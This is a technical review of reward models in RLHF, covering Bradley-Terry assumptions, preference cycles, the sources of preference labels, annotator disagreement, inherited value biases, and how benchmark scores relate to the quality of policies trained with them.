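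Assuming that each answer has one true value causes problems when people want different things. If half of all readers always prefer a short answer and the other half always prefer a long one, the fitted gap between the two scores is zero, the same as for two answers that nobody can tell apart. The scores therefore don't show whether readers are indifferent or divided, and their meaning depends on who the annotators were.

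The noise also probably differs from pair to pair. Almost any reader will notice a misspelt word in the first line of a story, while many will miss a plot hole. Annotators will therefore agree more about the spelling, so the misspelt word can lower a story's score more than the plot hole does, even if every reader who noticed both would consider the plot hole more important. A policy that maximises the score would then learn to fix the flaws that are easy to notice.

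The shape of the curve matters much less. Assuming Gaussian noise instead gives Thurstone's model, which is older than Bradley and Terry's. If A beats B 82% of the time and B beats C 82% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A beats C 95.3% of the time, and Thurstone's predicts 96.5%. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of a broader probabilistic framework, so developers can relax these assumptions and still use scores.

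Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need only rank responses correctly, and that the Bradley-Terry loss is one of several ways to achieve this. Another is an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response was a winner. Correct ranking is enough for best-of-N, but GRPO also uses the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. Squaring the meal plans' scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 gives 1, 4, 9 and 36, which keeps their order but lowers Plan C's advantage from 0 to −0.25, so training would make that plan less likely. For reinforcement learning, the formula therefore has to get the distances roughly right as well as the order. Lambert considers it a useful approximation that often works well, and *From Approximation to Emergence* describes it as a local approximation to a complex feedback process.

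### Preferences that go round in a circle

Any set of scores puts responses in a single order, so if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. People's combined choices may not follow this rule, even when each person's own choices do.

Imagine that someone asks whether to accept a job in another city. Answer A makes a firm recommendation, B lists the pros and cons, and C asks questions about the person's situation. Three readers rank them:

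| Reader | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Readers 1 and 3 prefer answer A to B, readers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and readers 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each answer therefore beats one of the others and loses to the other by two votes to one, a pattern known as Condorcet's paradox.

The Bradley-Terry model gives a probability of two thirds only when the gap between two scores is log 2, or about 0.69. The cycle would therefore require A to score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A. No scores can meet all three conditions, because the gaps would add up to 2.08, but they must add up to zero, since each score is added once and subtracted once.

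If the data contain all three comparisons equally often, the best fit gives the three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The average loss is then 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicted the true probabilities, a difference that would be easy to miss. Under GRPO, a group of these three answers would get advantages of zero, so the policy would learn nothing from it.

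The outcome is worse if annotators never compare C with A. Scores of 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C then fit the remaining comparisons perfectly. The model predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, although two readers out of three prefer C. Training would push the policy towards A, and the error would not show up in the loss. Missing comparisons like this are normal, since each response usually appears in only one comparison. The example shows that cycles can do damage, but not that they are common.

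### Models that compare two answers directly

A pairwise preference model avoids the problem by reading both responses together and returning the probability that the first one wins. It can give A a two-thirds chance of beating B, B the same chance against C, and C the same chance against A, because it doesn't have to give each response a single score. Such models also do well on ordinary tests. When Lambert and colleagues published their leaderboard, a pairwise model built on Llama 3 8B scored 85.7, behind ArmoRM at 89.0 but ahead of FsfairX, a standard single-score model of the same size, at 83.6. The benchmark can't measure any advantage on cycles, because each item has only two responses and a fixed winner.

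When a reward model reads both responses together, its verdict can depend on which comes first, whereas separate scores always give consistent probabilities in both orders. Comparing every pair in a large group also takes a lot of compute.

Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) address both difficulties in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*. Their method splits the responses to a prompt into random pairs and has a judge compare each pair twice, with the order swapped. A response that wins both times gets a positive reward, and the other gets a negative one. If the verdicts conflict, the method leaves the pair out of the update. A group of 64 responses needs only 64 verdicts. In role-playing tests with models of up to 3 billion parameters, responses from policies trained this way fell into about 30% more distinct clusters than those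 from policies trained with ordinary GRPO. The method also rewards diversity separately and gives longer winners a smaller reward, so this result is only weak evidence that pairwise comparison itself helps.

Comparing pairs also doesn't settle what the policy should do about a cycle. A would get a positive reward when compared with B and a negative one when compared with C. If the policy mostly wrote A, C would win most of its comparisons and become more common, and then B would gain on C, so training could keep cycling through the three answers. One coherent aim is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which here means writing each answer a third of the time. This is a different goal from finding the best answer, and the developer has to decide whether it is the right one.

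### Training choices that change the result

Reward models trained with the same loss can still differ considerably. Malik and colleagues trained about 120 of them for REWARDBENCH 2, varying the base model, the data, the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the training data). The base model made a large difference. With the same mix of preference data, the best reward model built on the original Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, and the best one built on Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 72.8. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the scores were 68.2 and 73.3. Reward models built on Qwen's instruction-tuned model did particularly well on maths, as Qwen itself does. Reward models also tended to rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models ranked it.

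The random reward head causes another problem. Early in training, its errors flow back into the network and can distort hidden states that were useful for understanding text. Yang and colleagues counter this by keeping the original output layer alongside the reward head and training both on the same hidden states:

$$L_{\text{total}}=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

In the simplest version, *L*<sub>text</sub> is low when the model assigns a high probability to the chosen responses, and α sets the weight of this term. The hidden states must therefore remain good enough for generating text. With 400,000 training pairs, accuracy on new pairs from the same source rose only from 72.1% to 73.2%. On HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness with different kinds of prompts, it rose from 73.4% to 79.8%. With a tenth of the data, the gain on that test was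 larger, from 70.3% to 78.7%. In PPO experiments, the regularised models were also less prone to over-optimisation, as measured by a separate reward model. The GRM family takes its name from this method.

Some datasets record how much better the chosen response was, and a developer can build this margin, *m*, into the loss. One version, −log σ(*r<sub>c</sub>* − *r<sub>r</sub>* − *m*), demands a wider gap when the margin is larger. Another, −*m* log σ(*r<sub>c</sub>* − *r<sub>r</sub>*), multiplies the ordinary loss by the margin, which has the same effect as including the pair *m* times. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) works out the losses for several cases, including these:

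| Predicted gap | Annotated margin | Ordinary loss | Subtracted margin | Multiplied margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 3 (correct) | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| −1 (wrong) | 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| −1 (wrong) | 3 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |

Subtracting the margin penalises the model even when it correctly scores the preferred answer well above the other. It also means σ of the score gap is no longer the predicted chance of winning. The benefits are uncertain. In tests by Yang and colleagues on the first RewardBench, a subtracted margin raised the average score of a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 400,000 pairs from 68.2 to 70.2, but lowered that of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 pairs from 68.2 to 62.8. Label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, gave equally inconsistent results.

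The usual advice on epochs is to stop after one, which Lambert describes as the most common practice, to avoid overfitting. Malik and colleagues found this too strict. They picked out the best reward model for each of 18 combinations of base model and data, and eight of these had trained for two epochs. The best number depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. These are the average benchmark scores from their initial trials, in which "Tülu" as a base model means the 8B version after supervised fine-tuning:

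| Base model and preference data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu, Tülu data | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tülu, Tülu data | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tülu, Tülu data | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tülu, Skywork data | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Tülu data | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A second epoch improved results at the two lower learning rates but worsened them at the highest, where a third epoch worsened them further. The gains of 0.3 points for Qwen and 1.1 for the Skywork data may be due to chance, because Malik and colleagues list pairs of reward models with identical settings whose scores also differ by about a point.

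## Whose preferences the score records

The argument for training on the score from a downloaded reward model begins with the claim that the score records what people prefer. Whether it does depends largely on who labelled the training pairs, and for the best-known open reward models, other AI systems labelled most of them.

### Paid annotators, platform users and GPT-4

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are among the most carefully collected public sets of human judgements. For the second, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) paid about 1,000 annotators in the United States to rate responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each response. To make preference pairs, developers usually treat the response with the higher helpfulness rating as the preferred one.

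*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 direct comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge answers to science questions and work experience to judge code. They could search the internet but not consult a language model. Their choices also reflect the instructions they were given, such as to penalise replies in the wrong language and to check whether code had enough comments. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained their reward models in *RRC* on this dataset.

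Chatbot Arena collects votes from its own users, who ask whatever they like and pick the better of two answers. Other datasets replace people with a language model. *UltraFeedback* (2023) used GPT-4, and tested it on 400 pairs that three students also judged. With ties allowed, GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with one another. It agreed with their majority verdict 68.6% of the time. But when GPT-4 is the only judge, its quirks recur throughout the dataset, whereas those of many different annotators partly cancel out. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point to its known preference for its own responses and for those of models trained to imitate it.

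The source of the labels affects what a reward model learns. Liu and colleagues, the developers of Skywork-Reward-V2, trained a reward model on each of several dozen public datasets. Three of the results show the contrast:

| Training data | Who labelled it | Accuracy on Arena votes | RM-Bench | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 100,000 votes | Platform users | 69.4 | 58.4 | 61.7 |
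| HelpSteer3 | Paid annotators | 65.5 | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 64.4 | 71.8 | 68.8 |

Training reward models on Arena votes gave the best predictions of other Arena votes but poor results on RM-Bench, which tests whether they favour substance over style. The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so differences between the labellers can't fully explain the results. Still, the preferences recorded evidently depend on who is choosing and what they are doing when they choose.

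### How much of the data people labelled

Many popular training sets mix several sources. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of the labels in Preference 700K, the collection behind ArmoRM. Their own set of about 80,000 pairs for the first Skywork models breaks down like this:

| Part | Pairs | Share | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
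| Magpie | 59,539 | 73% | ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | Human ratings |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | Human safety labels and a rule |

People therefore contributed to at most 17% of the labels. Even this figure overstates their role, because the WildGuardMix pairs follow a rule that ranks refusal above compliance if the request is harmful and below it otherwise. Only the HelpSteer2 pairs, 9% of the total, rest on people's judgements of how good the responses were.

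In the Magpie part, language models wrote both the prompts and the responses. ArmoRM scored five responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected responses. A first-generation Skywork score for a wedding toast therefore partly reflects GPT-4's preferences, passed on through ArmoRM. ArmoRM can also pass on errors. Liu, Zeng and colleagues noticed that it often rated responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those from 70-billion-parameter Llama models. They subtracted 0.1 from the smaller model's scores when choosing which pairs to keep, which restored the order they expected.

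The set also contains few open-ended tasks. Half of the Magpie pairs are about mathematics, while 794 (1.3%) involve creative writing and 330 involve role play.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 arrived at 26 million pairs

For the second generation, Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. In over 99% of them, a language model had written the prompt, the responses or both. The first stage of sorting combined human and AI labour:

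1. Language models describe each pair in a pool of unverified data. They note the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, which qualities a good answer needs, and a guideline for judging this particular pair.
2. Human annotators check some of the pairs and correct the descriptions. They must use a search engine to verify facts and may consult language models, but they make the final decision. These pairs become the "gold" set.
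3. The team trains a reward model on "silver" pairs, which language models have labelled, and tests it on the gold set.
4. For each gold pair, a search retrieves similar unverified pairs, and it retrieves more where the reward model did badly. A wrong prediction brings in eight. A correct one brings in four if the model gave the right answer a probability of 60%, and one if it gave 90%.
5. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar gold pairs as examples, and the team combines their verdicts. The cycle then returns to step 3.

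Eight rounds produced roughly a million pairs. The second stage used no human labour. Language models judged a pair again only when the best reward model from the first stage disagreed with its existing label. A label also had to match the output of a separate reward model, trained only on gold pairs, and that of either the language models or the best first-stage model.

This left 26 million pairs and removed 14 million. When the team swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in discarded pairs and added them to the training data, the 8B model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. In many public pairs, the response labeled "chosen" seems to be the worse one by the benchmarks' standards.

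The quality of the pairs mattered far more than their number. In tests on an earlier pool of 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unsorted pairs to the seed data gave no improvement. Adding sorted pairs kept raising the score, and with about 290,000 of them, a model with 8 billion parameters beat the best previous open model, which had 70 billion. In a single-round test, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3.

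Humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, under 2% of the final set. Fewer than 20 annotators did this work, including some of the paper's authors. The team reports 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over about nine months, which would come to only around 100,000.

In another test, the seed model scored 71.0. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised this to 71.4. Adding the descriptions from step 1 raised it to 72.1, and adding search engines and AI assistants as well raised it to 74.2. Most of the gain thus came from giving annotators information and tools, which suggests that they were mainly correcting errors. They had to follow the guideline for each pair rather than their own taste, and they discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which response was better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences.

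The result is closer to a well-researched judgment than to a record of what people like. This helps with a question about tax, but less clearly with a poem. The sorting did bring the scores closer to ordinary users' choices. The second-generation 8B model built on Llama 3.1 predicts 77.3% of Arena votes, compared with 62.2% for its predecessor, though some of the improvement may come from other Arena votes in its training data.

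### When annotators disagree

Even a dataset labelled entirely by people mixes different preferences. Lambert and colleagues note that accuracy on older test sets, such as Anthropic's data on helpfulness and OpenAI's on summaries, reaches at most 60% to 70% because annotators disagree. If 65% of people prefer one response and the test records one random person's choice, a model without information about that person can be right at most 65% of the time, by always picking the majority's favourite.

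Dataset builders usually treat disagreement between annotators as a defect. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, it started at 0.465. Clearer instructions and the removal of unreliable annotators raised it to 0.706, and dropping the samples with the widest disagreement raised it to 0.791. The published dataset leaves out about half of all annotations. Some of these were careless, but Wang, Dong and colleagues recognise that others may have reflected real differences in taste.

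Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, went back to the individual annotations, including those the HelpSteer2 team had excluded. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about the winner and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This applied to 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. The researchers then looked for the causes in 50 diverging pairs from each dataset, allowing more than one cause per pair:

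| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The samples are small, and the researchers often disagreed about the causes. But errors that some annotators missed or excused clearly explain only a minority of the cases, and in most cases people wanted different things.

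Single-score models don't reflect disagreement among annotators. When annotators agreed on a winner, the 27B Skywork model gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 84%. When most annotators called the pair a tie, the average was still 76%. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap between two scores indicates disagreement. On a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, the single-score models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every annotator's vote.

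### One score for two groups of readers

Suppose that 60% of people want a short answer to a question about descaling a kettle, and 40% want a detailed one. If each training label comes from one random person, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. This is an accurate summary, since the model predicts that 60% of people will choose the short answer. The trouble starts when a policy maximises the score. If the starting model writes both kinds equally often, the ideal policy writes them in the ratio

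$$\frac{\pi^{*}(\text{short})}{\pi^{*}(\text{detailed})}=\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β at 1, 60% of the answers are short, which matches the share of readers who prefer them. The share of short answers rises to 69% with β at 0.5 and to 98% with β at 0.1. GRPO's advantages don't depend on the size of the majority. In a group of two short and two detailed answers, the short ones get an advantage of 1 and the detailed ones −1, the same values they would get if every reader preferred short answers.

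Combining or filtering the annotators' votes widens the gap before training even begins. The table assumes three random annotators per pair, many pairs of this kind, and β at 0.1:

| Labels used for training | Share favouring the short answer | Score gap | Short answers per detailed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote | 60% | 0.41 | 58 |
| Majority of three | 65% | 0.61 | About 450 |
| Only pairs where all three agree | 77% | 1.22 | About 190,000 |

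Filters used in practice usually don't require unanimity. HelpSteer3, for example, dropped a pair only if its three closest ratings differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. But any filter that removes disagreement tends to make the majority look larger than it is.

Using the average preference is defensible. If the policy knows nothing about the reader, always writing the short answer satisfies 60% of people. Copying the split would satisfy only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), because many readers would get the answer meant for the other group. Annotators' preferences also didn't diverge on most pairs in the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied. And people share some standards. In HelpSteer2, ratings for helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94.

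This defence assumes that everyone cares equally. If the 60% would hardly mind a longer answer, while the 40% can't descale the kettle without the details, the detailed answer is the better default. Votes don't measure how much people care. The defence is also weaker for creative writing, where taste matters more and there is often no shared standard of correctness.

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to a single average. Zhang and colleagues trained *distributional* models, which predict an average score and how widely people's opinions vary. One version raised the score for identifying divisive pairs in MultiPref from 0.46 to 0.62, and predicted choices as accurately as an ordinary reward model (66.4% against 66.3%). A developer could use the predicted spread to leave divisive prompts out of training. But maximising the average alone would still produce short answers for everyone.

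A *multi-objective* model scores several qualities separately, so a developer can decide openly how much brevity should count. ArmoRM is a model of this kind, but it doesn't solve the kettle problem, because its gate sets the weight of each quality from the prompt, and both groups of readers send the same prompt. A *personalised* model could satisfy everyone by scoring each answer for a particular reader, but it needs information about that reader. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work on such models relied on simulated disagreements that the researchers had defined themselves.

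### Opinions and values from outside the labels

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found no evidence that describing the reader in the prompt is an effective way to personalise a reward model's scores. In the study, seven open reward models scored every answer option for survey questions on politics, science and personal life. The scores were converted into percentages and compared with the answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States. How closely a model matched people overall depended mainly on the model, but the ranking of the groups was fairly consistent across models. The closest matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Prompts designed to steer the scores towards a particular group did not remove the differences.

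These were older models, and converting their scores into percentages makes the ranking harder to interpret. A model with small gaps between its scores gives all options nearly equal percentages, so it will seem to match any group whose opinions are evenly spread. The study still shows that a reward model can favour some groups' opinions without anyone intending it.

Some of these leanings may come from the language model on which a reward model is built. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Their method scores every token in the model's vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work with this method, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based model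 to variations of "Freedom", though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

To measure such differences, the researchers used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and compared how the models ranked words from a list that psychologists had validated. Some words concern *agency*, meaning individual goals and achievement ("success", "skills"), and others *communion*, meaning relationships ("love", "friends"). For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The effect was moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

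The results were less clear for a second list, of moral terms. When the question was positive, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models also ranked the words higher when the question asked for the worst thing, so the difference can't simply reflect approval.

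Christian and colleagues found the same split between agency and communion in the language models themselves, both before and after instruction training. They compared the probability *q* that Llama gives a token with Gemma's probability *p*, using

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

The first factor gives little weight to tokens that neither model would ever write, whose probabilities can differ a thousandfold between the models without any practical effect. The second is the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. "Freedom" ranked first among about 85,500 tokens, and "Love" ranked second from last, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

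The researchers then trained their own reward models on a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 Skywork preference pairs, the difference between the two was largest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, more data reduced the difference, but largely offsetting it took about 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even further towards communion than those built on Gemma, and after 100,000 pairs they still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models.

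The difference was also large in two models from the GRM family, which were trained on more than 630,000 preference pairs. The text-generation objective in GRM training may help preserve the base model's leanings, but the researchers didn't test this separately.

One-word answers are very different from essays or advice, although the earlier study found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens. The controlled runs also used small models and LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and may leave more of the base model intact than full training would. Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on about 250 times as many pairs as the largest of these runs, so its Llama and Qwen versions may differ less. But its pairs come mostly from factual questions and code, and only about 4% involve creative writing, so they may do little to change a preference for freedom over love.

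## What benchmark accuracy says about usefulness in training

Developers usually choose a downloaded reward model by its benchmark score, which they take as evidence that it ranks unfamiliar responses correctly. Leading reward models now do well on these benchmarks. To test whether a higher score also leads to a better policy, several teams have trained policies with many different reward models.

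### What the test items look like

The first RewardBench, from 2024, has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The reward model scores the two separately and gets the item right if the chosen response scores higher, so guessing gives 50%. Some items are easy by design, such as the 100 pairs in the Chat section that pair an answer from GPT-4 Turbo with one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. The Reasoning section includes pairs of working and faulty code, and Chat Hard includes rejected responses that are polished but answer a slightly different question. On an early leaderboard from Lambert and colleagues, the reward model FsfairX already got 99.4% on Chat, but only 65.1% on Chat Hard.

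If a strong model writes the chosen response and a weak model writes the rejected one, a reward model can pick the chosen response by recognising the strong model's style. To prevent this, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write both responses in most pairs. In one example, about Schrödinger's cat, the 8B reward model URM gave 4.48 to a correct sentence that mentions quantum superposition and 4.47 to an incorrect version that replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A longer version with the same error got 4.66.

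Each response in RM-Bench has three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. "Hard" accuracy is the share of correct judgments when the wrong response has the more elaborate style. In 2024, the first Skywork 8B model scored 46.6% on this measure, below the 50% expected from guessing.

REWARDBENCH 2 usually offers one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing gives only 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots, which makes it unlikely that reward models have trained on them. Malik and colleagues divided the benchmark into six domains:

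| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right | Best single-score model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | 81.3 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" | 45.0 |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the correct result | 71.6 |
| Safety | 450 | It declines what it should decline | 96.9 |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the prompt, not a slightly altered one | 97.6 |
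| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers, such as any colour of the rainbow | 88.3 |

The Ties questions come closest to open-ended tasks, because several answers are equally good. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong is wider than the spread among the right answers. Suppose the right answers "red" and "green" score 3.2 and 3.0, and the wrong answer "beige" scores 1.1. The gap is 1.9 and the spread is 0.2, which is a good result. If "green" scored 1.3, the order would still be correct, but the gap would be 0.2 and the spread 1.9. Even with the first set of scores, GRPO would train the policy to favour "red" in a group with only "red" and "green" answers, because it ignores how small the difference between their scores is.

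The way Malik and colleagues produced wrong answers probably makes reward models look slightly better than they are. For some of the factual questions, the researchers instructed language models to insert subtle errors. Reward models detected these more easily than the errors that language models make without prompting, which are the only kind a policy makes in training.

These benchmarks also contain little open-ended work. Liu, Yao and colleagues removed 286 prompts unrelated to factual knowledge from RM-Bench's chat questions. RewardBench 2's Focus domain includes requests for writing, but its wrong answers miss the point of the request. A developer can therefore learn little from these scores about whether a reward model can tell a gripping short story from a dull one.

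### Scores since 2024

In mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as an LLM judge, had the top score on REWARDBENCH 2 at 77.2. The 27B QRM led the single-score models at 76.7. A year later, *Skill-RM* listed the second-generation Skywork 8B model at 84.1, ahead of a 32B Qwen3 model that graded responses against written criteria (82.3).

Progress on RM-Bench has been faster. According to *Patterning in Practice*, the same Skywork model gets 86.5% of the hard comparisons right, and its experimental version gets 93.5%. The Qwen3 version with 8 billion parameters gets 70.1%, so the choice of base model still matters a lot.

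Some of the gains on older tests may come from developers tuning their models to those tests. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves, and they suspect that developers had been optimizing for the first version.

High scores on short answers also don't guarantee good results on long ones. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (November 2026) tests reward models on research reports. A reward model must score the best report above all the others or, in a stricter test, put all the reports in the right order. The pairwise Llama 3 model that came second on that early RewardBench leaderboard scores between 0 and 39, depending on the measure, and a Mistral 7B reward model scores between 24 and 61. Both models are old, and the pairwise one is at a disadvantage because its developers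 trained it to compare texts rather than score them individually.

### The same reward models in best-of-16 and PPO

Malik and colleagues checked whether REWARDBENCH 2 predicts results in use. For best-of-N, they had Tülu 3 8B write 16 responses to each prompt from seven test sets, which cover maths, code, reasoning, factual questions, precise instructions and general chat. At this stage, Tülu had only learned to imitate example answers. Each of 113 reward models then picked its favourite responses, and the researchers graded the picks. The reward models' benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with these grades. (A correlation of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship.)

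This is strong evidence that benchmark accuracy matters for best-of-N, but the conditions favoured a high correlation. The researchers chose a weak model to write the responses because stronger ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, got so many answers right that the reward model's choice made little difference. The reward models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

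The team then ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from the same Tülu model. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO, and a version trained by DPO on the Tülu preference data reached 60.3. The table shows nine of the PPO runs. The last two columns come from different sets of tasks, so scores are only comparable within a column.

| Reward model's base | Its training data | REWARDBENCH 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
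|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 8B | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 8B | Tülu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 8B | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 8B | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 8B | Deliberately corrupted | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 8B | Deliberately corrupted | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
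| Tülu 8B | Deliberately corrupted | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Nine of the 17 runs used a reward model from the Tülu family that had been trained with correct labels on the kind of prompts used for PPO. These reward models scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Within this group, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.26, which can't be distinguished from zero with so few runs. Across all 17 runs, the correlation is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without the corrupted reward model that scored 6.1.

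The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and were also the best at picking from 16 responses. But in PPO they raised the policy's score by at most 2.3 points, compared with about 6 points for the matched Tülu models. Training prompts also mattered, as two Tülu-based reward models trained only on Skywork data produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5. Repeating the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty did not close the gap.

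This effect is surprisingly large, given that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B come from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. The experiments don't identify the cause. The policy may drift towards text that a reward model from another lineage scores inaccurately. Another possibility is specific to PPO, whose value network often starts as a copy of the reward model and may then fit the policy poorly. The rule also has exceptions, since Bhaskar and colleagues successfully trained Qwen policies with a Llama-based reward model.

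The levelling-off among matched reward models may mean that accuracy beyond a moderate level adds nothing, or that the nine tasks can't show the improvement. Most of the tasks have checkable answers, like maths problems and factual questions, and a reward model that is better at judging prose would hardly change those results. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run, chosen from several settings. This hides any damage from training too long, so the runs provide little evidence about how safe it is to maximise the scores.

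### Copying the recipe

Malik and colleagues advise developers who plan to use PPO to "take the recipe" of a leading reward model instead of downloading the model. Developers would train their own reward model with the same preference data and training settings, but start from a model in the policy's family and include prompts like those they plan to use in reinforcement learning.

This advice goes against using off-the-shelf reward models, but following it takes relatively little compute. Training an 8B reward model took the team 64 GPU hours per epoch, while a PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU hours. One epoch of reward model training therefore uses about a twelfth as much compute as a PPO run. Following the advice does require the original preference data, which developers don't always release. The experiments give no reason to avoid off-the-shelf reward models for best-of-N.

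### Policies in front of human voters

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, judged reward models by what people thought of the policies trained with them. They picked nine general reward models, most of which had done well on RewardBench. They generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and scored them with every reward model. For each reward model, they then built a set of preference pairs, with the highest-scoring response to a prompt as the chosen one and a random lower-ranked response as the rejected one. They trained a separate copy of Llama on each set with DPO and entered all nine in Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes over six days without knowing which model was which.

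The table combines the results with the reward models' accuracy on earlier Arena votes about hard prompts. The accuracy figures come from Frick and colleagues' online summary, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*.

| Reward model | Accuracy on votes, hard prompts | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 1204 |
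| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| None (Llama before DPO) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork 8B, first generation | 62.4% | 1176 |
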